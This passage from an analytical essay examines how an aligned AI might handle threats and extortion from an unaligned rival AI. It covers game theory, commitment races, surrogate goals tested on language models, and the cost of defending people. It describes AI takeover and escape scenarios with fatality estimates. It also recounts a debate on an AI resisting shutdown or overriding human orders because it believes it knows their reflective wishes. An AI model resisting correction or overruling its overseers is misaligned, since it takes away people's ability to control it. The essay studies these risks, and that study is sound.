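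Some concessions would themselves cause such a shift. Goldstein's examples are letting an AI improve itself and giving up the ability to turn it off. The demand for time to build robots in Shulman's scenario is another. Complying might make people safer this month but much less safe next year, once the unaligned AI no longer needed them. Over the longer period, *p′* could be higher than *p*, and the aligned AI should then refuse the demand even if complying would do no other harm.

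Limits on violence may also be harder to maintain between humans and AIs than between countries. Countries have a reason to spare each other's cities because each has cities of its own. Goldstein argues that an AI may have no civilians or territory for people to spare in return, and that its data centres may stand inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people nearby. One of his remedies is to give AIs a physical territory. Another, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking.

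Goldstein considers AIs of roughly human-level power that face humanity directly. One reader of the forum post introducing the paper doubted that either side would be unified, and another thought negotiating with such an AI might be like negotiating with a hurricane. Goldstein answered that the argument requires only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Even so, if several rivals had the same weapon, a promise from one would not bind the others, and each deal would provide less safety.

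If the aligned side distrusts its rival's promises, it will concede less to threats, but this does not protect anyone. In the bargaining model, the alternative to a deal is war. A rival that cannot make a believable promise may gain nothing from threats, so it may attack instead and kill the people the aligned side is trying to protect.

### A rival that lives off people

An unaligned AI may hold back because it profits from what people produce. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Henry Thompson, 2025) models an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips, while humans own the zinc. If governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If they cannot, but people can flee to rival AIs, it takes less so that they will stay. If it is too powerful to punish and nobody can leave, it still has to consider how much zinc people will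 produce next year if it takes too much now.

In this last case, the AI can take everything now, after which people produce much less, or it can tax them and leave them a reason to keep working. Let *S* be what it gains by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it can take in each later year, and *T* what it gains every year from taxation. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it places on next year's gains relative to this year's. Taxation is better when

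δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* = 10, *s* = 1 and *T* = 4, the AI should choose taxation if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might pay for goods in advance if people refused to produce more than they needed to survive. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is short-sighted.

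Like a need for human workers, this interest in output makes extermination a poor threat but doesn't rule out smaller ones. The model is also more about people's survival than their influence. An AI that successfully coerces people into giving up 40% of what they produce every year has a strong reason to keep them alive so that it can continue.

The protection also depends on people being worth keeping. Thompson argues that human work could remain useful even if the AI were better at everything, because the AI could save its computing power for harder tasks. But people also use land and energy, which the AI might prefer to give to machines. Thompson grants that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect of its activities. He suggests people could pay it to stop. For an aligned AI, this payment would be much like a concession to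 a threat, even if the rival had never threatened anyone.

### Killing people to win

A rival might kill people without demanding anything, because their deaths help it win or because the people are in its way. This is brute force in Schelling's sense. The rival doesn't need to make credible threats or assurances, and an aligned AI cannot prevent the deaths by conceding, because the rival offers no terms.

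Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. It gives three reasons people might be killed: mass killing might make the takeover more likely to succeed, rapid industrial growth might destroy the conditions people need to live, or the AIs might actively want people dead. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction.

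Industrial growth contributes most to the estimate. An AI with total power and no reason to spare people would eventually kill them as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce its long-run resources by less than a billionth. Even a slight motivation to spare people could therefore save them from this danger. The AI might care about people itself, or others who cared, such as aliens it met later, might reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 70% that some slight motivation exists and is enough. It might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, or if several AIs were racing to expand and could not coordinate. One reader accepted the reasoning but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little.

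Slight concern would do much less to prevent killing during the takeover. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial growth does not cause extinction, the takeover kills about 25% of people in expectation, though the share could be almost none or a majority. Less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill, because they would find it harder to win otherwise, though they might spare people to keep human allies. A rival facing a capable aligned AI would be in this weaker position. But the estimates assume that the AIs win, so they don't measure how likely a rival would be to carry out a particular threat.

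John Clark Levin disagreed with Greenblatt, arguing in a reply that a rogue superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He expected people to fight back rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Their defences might limit deaths for a while, but deaths could soar once hospitals, armies and power grids failed. Levin compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also thought that an AI in rebellion might behave irrationally instead of calculating the most efficient way to achieve its goals.

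Levin gave a 29% chance that humans go extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in captivity, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. They imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Neither estimate is based on data about AI takeovers, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

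Levin's argument fits a war of extermination better than it fits coercion. A rival making threats needs survivors to bargain over, and it can decide how many people to kill, whereas nobody chooses how many passengers die in an air crash. His point about irrationality applies to both cases. An erratic AI might easily convince people that it would carry out a threat, as Ellsberg's account suggests, but struggle to convince them that it would stop if they complied.

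### Threatening to destroy everything

Christiano's example of a minority that threatens to destroy the world is a case of what he calls *value-sensitive bargaining*, in which a group's bargaining power depends on what it values. The minority, the Y-agents, are dangerous partly because carrying out the threat would lose them only their own 1% of the resources, while the majority, the X-agents, would lose 99%. If agreeing to an even split would remove the danger completely, the X-agents should accept once they think refusing carries about a 50% chance of destruction.

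A rival AI can carry out a threat against people and still keep everything it wants, as long as it survives any retaliation and no longer needs human workers. This makes the threat more credible than one to destroy something the rival wants for itself, but it works only on an AI that cares about those people. A utilitarian AI that would give up little to protect them would still give up a great deal to protect the galaxies it hoped to use if a rival threatened to destroy them. Sheltering people would not help in that case, because the rival would be threatening the future use of those galaxies instead of the people.

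## Whether refusing to give in removes the threat

Extortion is worth attempting only if the victim might give in. If an aligned AI never gave in to threats, and its rivals knew this, they would gain nothing by threatening to harm people. But people would be as fragile as before, and a rival could still attack them.

### When refusal works

Suppose a rival demands influence worth 20 and threatens harm that the AI would give up 100 to prevent. The rival would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. For simplicity, assume the rival always does the harm if the AI refuses. Otherwise, it does the harm only if it gains from it. If the rival leaves the AI alone, both sides score 0.

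| Situation | Rival's expected gain from threatening | What happens | Aligned side's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival knows the AI will concede | 20 | Threat, concession | 20 |
| The rival knows the AI will refuse | −5 | No threat | 0 |
| The AI will refuse, but the rival thinks there is a 50% chance it will concede | 7.5 | Threat, refusal, harm | 100 |
| The rival expects a concession and binds itself before learning that the AI will refuse | 20 when it binds itself, −5 in the end | Threat, refusal, harm | 100 |
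| The rival knows the AI will refuse, but gains 10 from the harm itself | 10 | Harm | 100 |

When the rival knows the AI will refuse to give in, it makes no threat, so the AI never has to let anyone die to keep to its policy. The last three rows show how this can fail.

A commitment to refuse removes the threat only if the rival believes it. The rival gains 20 from a concession and loses 5 from a refusal, so it should make the threat whenever it thinks the chance of a concession is above one in five. If an AI is determined to refuse but its rival is only 50% sure of this, the rival should still make the threat, and the AI gets the worst result in the table.

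The AI also has to commit to refusing before the rival makes the threat. Once the rival has bound itself to carry out the threat, refusing comes too late to prevent it, and the AI loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if it refuses. It might still refuse in order to discourage other rivals, but that wouldn't help the people who died.

Finally, refusing removes the threat only if the rival doesn't benefit from the harm itself. If people's deaths help it win a war or clear land it wants, it will kill them even if the AI has a policy of refusing. Refusing is then a mistake, because the rival would rather have the 20 than the 10 it gets from killing, so giving in would save the people. The AI would therefore have to distinguish an extorter from a rival that would have attacked anyway, and an extorter has good reason to pretend it would have attacked anyway.

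A policy of refusal is therefore a gamble. In the example, an AI that concedes loses 20, while an AI that refuses loses 100 each time the rival threatens it anyway, so refusal is better only if it prevents more than four in five threats. If conceding would bring a second demand of the same size, that threshold falls to three in five. If the harm were 10,000 and the rival made only one demand of 20, refusal would have to prevent more than 99.8% of threats. An AI that protects more people has to be more confident that refusing works, because it loses more when a threat is carried out.

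### Evidence from kidnapping

The United States has had a policy of refusing concessions to terrorists since March 1973, as Brian Michael Jenkins recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). That month, the terrorist group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert F. Kennedy. When a reporter asked about the demand, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours after his answer was broadcast, the terrorists murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official.

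Jenkins, who began studying the policy for RAND in the 1970s, doubts that it deters kidnappers, who may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. These explanations roughly match the ways refusal fails in the table. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 US nationals kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably did not understand American policy, carried out 18 of the kidnappings. Kidnappers who did know the policy had reason to doubt it, because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and families and companies have always been free to pay.

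Jenkins thinks the most important reason is probably that some kidnappers don't care whether their demands are met. Some want publicity, or a human shield against bombing, and get it whether or not anyone pays. Others want to kill the hostages and blame the government, so they make demands they know it will reject.

The figures for different countries do not show an obvious benefit from refusing. The United States and the United Kingdom have the clearest policies against concessions, but they also had the most nationals kidnapped of the countries Jenkins compares: 356 Americans and 149 Britons, against 143 French and 108 Germans, whose governments reportedly pay. There may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places, though. Kidnappers also took only about eight Americans a year on average, too few to show the effect of a policy clearly.

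In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they grant concessions. They then modelled the number of kidnappings in each group over time, allowing the underlying rate to jump at particular dates. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

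The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jenkins also thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it, though he admits his basis for this is weak. Both studies could be right if paying makes the problem worse and refusing still leaves a lot of kidnapping. Weak policing might also explain part of what Brandt and colleagues found, since it could help terrorists win negotiations and encourage them to take more hostages.

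Even their largest estimate would not justify refusal in the example above. If conceding raises the number of threats by 87%, an AI that concedes faces 1.87 threats for every one it would face if it refused. It would lose about 37 by conceding to these at 20 each, but 100 by refusing the single threat. With deterrence this weak, refusing is better only when the threatened harm is less than about twice the demand.

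Refusal also seems dangerous for the hostages. According to New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, 81% of the European Union hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Some of this gap may come from the groups' particular hatred of the United States.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. A rival AI would probably know about a publicly announced policy and might be able to inspect the code that implements it, so ignorance and disbelief should be smaller problems than they are with kidnappers. A rival that profits from people's deaths would be just as indifferent to the policy. The biggest difference is that a government faces a long series of kidnappings and can sacrifice a few hostages to protect many others later. A threat to kill most of humanity might come only once, and if the rival carried it out, few people would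 be left to benefit from the AI's reputation for refusing.

When one target refuses to pay, kidnappers also look for another who will. When Argentina's government refused to give in, its urban guerrillas switched to kidnapping corporate executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An AI's refusal would similarly cover only the resources it controls. If companies and governments kept resources of their own, a rival could make its demands to them directly.

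### Racing to commit first

A rival that expects the AI to adopt a policy of refusal has a reason to commit to its threat first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides reason this way. Kokotajlo calls agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate. He also calls them cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats, however unfair, unless they care enough about their reputations.

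The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash. In the same way, a rival that has bound itself to release a pathogen unless it gets paid has an advantage over an AI that is still weighing up each threat. The AI has the advantage if it binds itself to refuse while the rival is still deciding whether to threaten.

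Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it decides, not on clock time. An aligned AI might announce its policy years before a rival existed, but the rival could still commit itself without learning what the policy was, and then the policy could not deter it.

Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, when they know little, and their commitments may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but judge bullying by different, respectable formulas for a fair deal. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

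Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of resources, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand 117 units in total, and each has committed to punishing the other for bullying. In Kokotajlo's version, they meet years later and end up locked into all-out war, although neither wanted to take advantage of the other.

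Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to see this coming, because the pressure is to commit before thinking it through, when they may not yet be wise enough. Kokotajlo also argues that the rarity of brutal threats among humans today may not carry over to AI, which could commit itself far more firmly than a person by altering its own code and might be harder to retaliate against. Still, Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that superintelligent AI could deal with it. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

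The race to commit first probably favours an unaligned AI. If commitments clash, the aligned side may lose its people, while a rival with good backups loses much less and so can commit sooner. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano lists commitments that help in bargaining but risk sacrificing part of the universe under recklessness. He doesn't think recklessness is a big deal overall, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than doing so by accident. That is a reason not to worry much about careless experiments, but it has little bearing on reckless bargaining.

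### Who decides

An aligned AI may also be slower to commit to refusing threats because it has to consult people. If those people can cancel the commitment, a rival can ignore the AI's policy and try to frighten them instead. If the AI overrules them, it may let them die while they are begging it to give in.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained why people sometimes gain by handing a negotiation to someone else. They can give an agent instructions that are hard to change, or choose one with different incentives. For example, a motorist may be tempted to settle a claim, but an insurance company has to consider its reputation in later cases, so its threat to sue is more believable. An AI that could not concede would give humanity the same advantage, but unlike most clients, humanity would be risking its survival.

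In a long discussion in the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised a more general form of this problem. Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between an AI's *corrigibility*, meaning roughly its willingness to accept human correction, and its success in long-term competition. Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do much worse than one that understands their goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. You may know that it is getting into better positions, but the only thing you can do about it is let your own AI choose all your moves.

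Christiano replied that the AI would do what its users would want on reflection, which would include gaining resources and leaving them in control. Dai noted that such an AI might resist being shut down if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its users would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that was not corrigible, but he thought it might still be sensible to make the AI always accept correction, as a safeguard.

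They were not discussing extortion, but their example is easy to adapt by replacing the order to shut down with an order to give in. People who have thought calmly about threats might want an AI that refuses them, but order it to give in once a plague was spreading. An AI that overrode the order could be carrying out their considered wishes, or it could have misjudged those wishes and be about to get them killed. From the outside, it would look the same as an AI that had stopped obeying.

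People could reduce the conflict by choosing the policy in advance and making it slow to reverse, for instance by requiring a vote and a month's delay. The rival could then gain little from a sudden panic, but it could still set a deadline longer than the delay or carry out the threat gradually. Making the policy irreversible would leave people unable to correct it if the rival turned out to profit from the harm. That seems a serious loss, given how many threats refusal might fail to prevent.

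### Giving the rival something else to threaten

Another proposal assumes that an AI may sometimes receive threats and sometimes concede, and is meant to keep people from getting hurt when it refuses. The AI is given a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent's owner adds only so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the owner cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Tobias Baumann named it the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

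Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) illustrate surrogate goals with an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice wants Bob to leave a market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the $100 she would have spent on advertisements, and Bob is unharmed.

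Using the earlier numbers, suppose the rival threatens a plague and there is a 70% chance that the AI concedes. The rival expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5, and the aligned side expects to lose 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. Now suppose the rival instead threatens to wreck some of its own servers, which would also lose it 5, and people have built the AI to respond exactly as it would to the plague threat. The rival still expects to gain 12.5, but the aligned side expects to lose only 14, because nobody dies when the AI refuses.

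Unlike a policy of never conceding, a surrogate goal does not make the rival worse off, so the rival has no reason to oppose it or race against it. People also don't have to work out how strong their bargaining position is. But the rival has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal instead of people, because both threats are worth the same to it. To give it one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to concede to the original threat. A rival might still ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and people would then face real threats with an AI whose behaviour they had changed without any benefit.

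The paper also tests whether language models can behave this way, using 101 scenarios that each pair an ordinary threat with a matching threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in one version and to burn its own money in the other. The models tested, all now old, include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

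Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model identified a threat to burn money, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh context without knowing that the original threat was harmless. The researchers also checked whether the models had started preventing money from being burned when nobody was threatening anyone. The three-step procedure changed their behaviour in such cases by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

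These results suggest that building an agent with a surrogate goal is feasible, but they don't show that a threatener would believe the agent has that goal. Some models had seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers used prompts that produced more varied behaviour.

Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model would be less inclined to concede if it knew the threat was harmless. The fresh context helps with this problem, but it could be worse in a real conflict because human overseers would have the same temptation. If they saw their AI giving away influence worth 20 to stop a rival from destroying its own servers, they would probably order it to stop. If the rival expected this, it would go back to threatening people. A surrogate goal therefore needs people to let their AI make concessions to protect something they do not care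 about, which may be harder than letting it refuse to make concessions to protect something they do care about.

It is also difficult to choose a stand-in so that the rival would lose the right amount by carrying out its threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener that knows better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to its reputation. Suppose that releasing the plague would bring retaliation, so that the rival would lose 50 instead of 5. It would then expect to lose 1 by threatening a plague, and would make no threat. But it would still expect to gain 12.5 by threatening the aligned AI's servers, so the surrogate goal would have created a threat where there was none. If the rival would lose more by attacking the stand-in than by releasing the plague, it would prefer to threaten the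 plague.

None of this helps against a rival that wants people dead or gains from killing them, because wrecking servers instead would not serve its purpose. Even when a surrogate goal works perfectly, the rival extracts as much influence as before. In the example, the aligned side's expected losses fall by more than two-thirds, but the remaining 14 is all influence lost to the rival.

### Bargaining as before, with less damage

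In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version of the idea, called a *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. It could reduce the damage from clashing commitments because the agents don't first have to agree on what is fair.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player would normally choose to dare or swerve. Instead, they agree to write their choices on paper and commit to actions that depend on what both have written. The table gives Player 1's payoff first.

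| Choices | Ordinary game | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The improvement comes partly from a third move, which would give Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it alone, but 8 is more than the total of 6 that the players get when at least one of them swerves, so in those cases they commit to this move and share the payoff. If both write "dare", they commit to a lottery with a 5/12 chance that they crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

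Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are the same as before. Someone who would have dared in the ordinary game should write "dare" in the new one. Even if the players disagree about who would have backed down, both can see that they do at least as well in every case. This relies on people playing games with the same structure in the same way, which is plausible but not guaranteed. An agent with less to fear from a crash might dare more often.

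*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that bargain through computer programs and can condition their behaviour on each other's programs. If the original demands would lead to conflict, the programs *renegotiate*. Each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Two AIs with incompatible ideas of fairness could keep their demands and still avoid most of the destruction. Under certain conditions, including assumptions about the agents' beliefs, neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

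A lottery would limit how much an aligned AI could lose in a commitment race. But each side would have to make commitments the other could trust, and a rival that cannot prove it will keep a promise to spare people may also be unable to prove it will honour a lottery. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agreements that need only commitments the parties can check afterwards. That requirement is weaker, but checking afterwards is of limited use if a party has broken a promise not to release a plague.

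## How large the defensive burden is

Refusing threats, deflecting them and bargaining more cleverly all change what a rival gains by threatening people, but they don't make people harder to kill. An aligned AI would therefore probably devote some resources to protecting people, and the argument's fourth premise is that the total burden would be large and hard to reduce. Nobody can measure this burden directly. Arithmetic can still show which parts of it matter, and in the 1960s the United States worked out in some detail what it would take to protect its cities from a determined enemy.

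### Adding up the costs

Protection, concessions and harm all count towards the defensive burden, and each affects the others. A shelter costs money, but it reduces the number of people a rival can kill, which also reduces what the rival can demand for sparing them. Let *S* be the aligned side's spending on protection, *C* its expected concessions and *L* the expected harm, measured as before by how much influence the aligned side would give up to prevent it. The burden is then

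*B* = min(*S* + *C* + *L*).

Here "min" means the lowest total the aligned side can reach with any mix of measures that meets its *protection standard*, which is how many people it must keep safe and how safe they must be. An example with invented numbers:

| Protection | Spending | Expected concessions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
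| Heavy | 25 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

With no protection, the aligned side puts no resources into defence but bears the largest total burden. Moderate protection gives the smallest. In general, the aligned side should keep adding protection until one more unit would reduce concessions and harm by only one unit. A strict standard can override this rule. If people insisted that the expected harm be no more than 2, only heavy protection would be enough, and the burden would rise from 18 to 27.

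### How many people have to survive

The protection standard could require the AI to save the species, most people or every person. Suppose people live in eight refuges, and each refuge has an independent 50% chance of surviving an attack. If the species survives as long as one refuge does, these defences have a 99.6% chance of saving it. They have a 0.4% chance of saving everyone, because all eight refuges would have to survive.

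An AI that needed people only for instructions might accept the lowest standard, but one that values people for themselves could not. It also could not promise to save everyone, a standard that no government meets even in peacetime. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, 8,000 would die on average, and the chance of losing nobody would be practically zero.

An AI that tried to guarantee every human's survival would put no limit on the resources it used for defense, and a rival could exhaust those resources by threatening a few people at a time. A workable standard probably has to accept some risk, for instance a 95% chance that at least 99% of people survive. Even that standard would allow 80 million deaths, so people might find it hard to agree to in advance.

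### What the burden does to the aligned side's share

Suppose the aligned side starts with a share *s* of all resources and loses a fraction *b* of what it has. If the rival loses nothing, the aligned side's new share is

*s*(1 − *b*) / [*s*(1 − *b*) + 1 − *s*].

A one-off loss of 20% reduces a side's share from 99% to 98.75%, or from 50% to 44.4%. These losses are modest. A burden that slows growth is much more serious, because the gap widens every year.

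Suppose both sides grow at a continuously compounded rate of 1.0 a year, which multiplies their resources by about 2.7 each year. If the aligned side has to devote a tenth of its current resources to protection every year, its growth rate falls to 0.9, and after 20 years the rival has grown 7.4 times as much. If protection instead takes a fixed amount each year, equal to a tenth of the aligned side's initial resources, the aligned side grows only about 10% less than the rival over the same period.

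| Burden on the aligned side | Final share if it starts with 99% | Final share if it starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 20% of its resources | 98.75% | 44.4% |
| Fixed yearly cost of 10% of its initial resources, for 20 years | 98.9% | 47.4% |
| Yearly cost of 10% of its current resources, for 20 years | 93% | 12% |

In the last two rows, protection takes the same amount of resources at the start. The fixed burden falls to about 4% of the aligned side's resources after one year and about 0.5% after three. Over the long run, it has the same effect as losing 10% once. The proportional burden never shrinks, and it would reduce even a 99% share to 50% in about 46 years.

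These are illustrations and not forecasts. An economy that grew at this rate for 20 years would end up nearly half a billion times as large. The result also depends on fast growth. If resources grew at only 5% a year, the same fixed defensive burden would exceed the aligned side's growth from the start and use up all its resources in about 14 years.

Some of the real burden is probably close to fixed. The number of people changes slowly, so shelters for all of them would take up a shrinking part of a rapidly growing economy. Leaving people the space they need to live may also take few resources. Greenblatt guessed that sparing people would delay a victorious AI's expansion by less than a month, although that AI would have no opponent left to exploit the delay. The burden is more likely to grow in proportion to the economy if the rival keeps putting part of its growing resources into attacking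 people and the aligned side has to keep up.

### Many ways to be attacked

A rival could attack people through disease, food, water, power, weapons and probably other routes that nobody has thought of. Suppose there are eight routes, each with a defence that holds 95% of the time. If the defences fail independently and the rival tries every route, the chance that they all hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To raise that chance to 95%, each defence would have to hold about 99.4% of the time. The aligned side would therefore have to defend eight routes instead of one and make each defence fail about an eighth as often.

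This calculation assumes that the rival can try every channel. If it could make only one attempt, its chance of success would be 5%, provided the eight defences were equally good. If one defence were weaker, a well-informed rival would attack that channel.

Defenders often rely on several layers of protection, an approach called the Swiss cheese model because each layer has holes but the holes rarely line up. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks will together stop 99.2%. But layers against disease don't stop an attack on the power grid. Under the so-called *single domain theorem*, an attacker defeats the whole defence if it can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover.

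The theorem is true almost by definition. It is harder to determine which victories would be enough. An AI might, for example, escape from its developer, trick someone into connecting it to a weapon of mass destruction, use the weapon once and threaten to use it again. That would be a victory in one domain, but the defenders could prevent it by stopping the AI at any one step. If the AI had a 50% chance at each of four steps, it would succeed about 6% of the time. An attacker benefits from having many channels, but less so when each channel requires many steps.

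The economics paper *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a contest in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. If there are enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if each front is easier to defend than to attack. The defender then gains no more on average by fighting than by giving up, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without effort. For an aligned AI, giving up might mean making a large concession or leaving some people unprotected.

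This bleak result assumes that a single breach means total defeat for the defender. That could be true of a pathogen that spreads worldwide from wherever it enters, but not of an attack that kills the people in one town. The assumption also fits a goal of saving every person much better than a goal of saving most people, which an AI could still achieve after losing on several fronts.

### Closing many routes at once

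Defenders do not always have to guard each weak point separately. Programmers can formally verify software, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. This rules out whole categories of flaws, including ones nobody has found. If such measures reduced the eight channels to two, and each remaining defence held 95% of the time, both would hold about 90% of the time.

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post, describes attack as showing that a vulnerability exists and defense as showing that none does. A defender can do this with a few general countermeasures, without understanding each possible attack.

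The post offers this as a possible exception to its main claim, that aligned AI can protect people indefinitely only if it has broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. Computer security specialists and hackers need the same understanding of computers, and both search for vulnerabilities. Police who fight armed terrorists must be able to shoot, and they also need skills that terrorists don't, such as tracking suspects. If the claim is right, people could not save money or avoid risk by relying on a weak AI to protect them from a strong one. The author thought the claim might be too strong and had not worked it out in detail.

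The thesis probably holds for unfamiliar attacks, which a defender has to recognise and respond to as they happen. It seems weaker for defences that work without recognising the attack, such as software proven to meet its specification. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, but it covers only what the programmers specified, and an attacker could still bribe the person who operates the software.

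### When both sides spend more

AI could increase the resources of attackers and defenders together. In Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, the balance between them depends on a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. To measure how easy it is to reach a level of success *S\**, Garfinkel and Dafoe use the ratio

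*D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S\**}.

The denominator is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect that success. If the defender has invested 10 and the attacker needs 2, the ratio is 5. This ratio is closely related to the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount a defender must spend to cancel one unit of an attacker's spending. Some earlier definitions treated the ratio as a constant, but Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that it can change as the defender invests more.

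One example is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the enemy can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half is worth much more than the first. Before the Second World War, France fortified only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the part France had left open. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

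In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the attacker gets better at finding places the defender has not covered. Once investment is high, further increases help the defender, who can then cover nearly everything.

A toy calculation with software flaws illustrates the pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*, which rises as both invest more. The attacker can use the flaws it finds and the defender misses, so it has 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws on average. That is 9 when *p* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. In an article for the defence policy website War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the end of this process, when the defender has found every discoverable flaw and the attacker has none left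 to exploit.

If attacks on people follow the same pattern, the burden would be heaviest for a limited period and then fall. That would give a rival reason to strike during that period and the aligned side reason to get through it quickly. But Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that while defence against drone swarms may follow the pattern, missile defence probably does not.

The burden may be greatest when attack has only a moderate advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and the wars they do fight are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be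 smaller and quicker. Even a quick war, however, could kill most of the people an aligned AI was protecting.

### The price of defending cities

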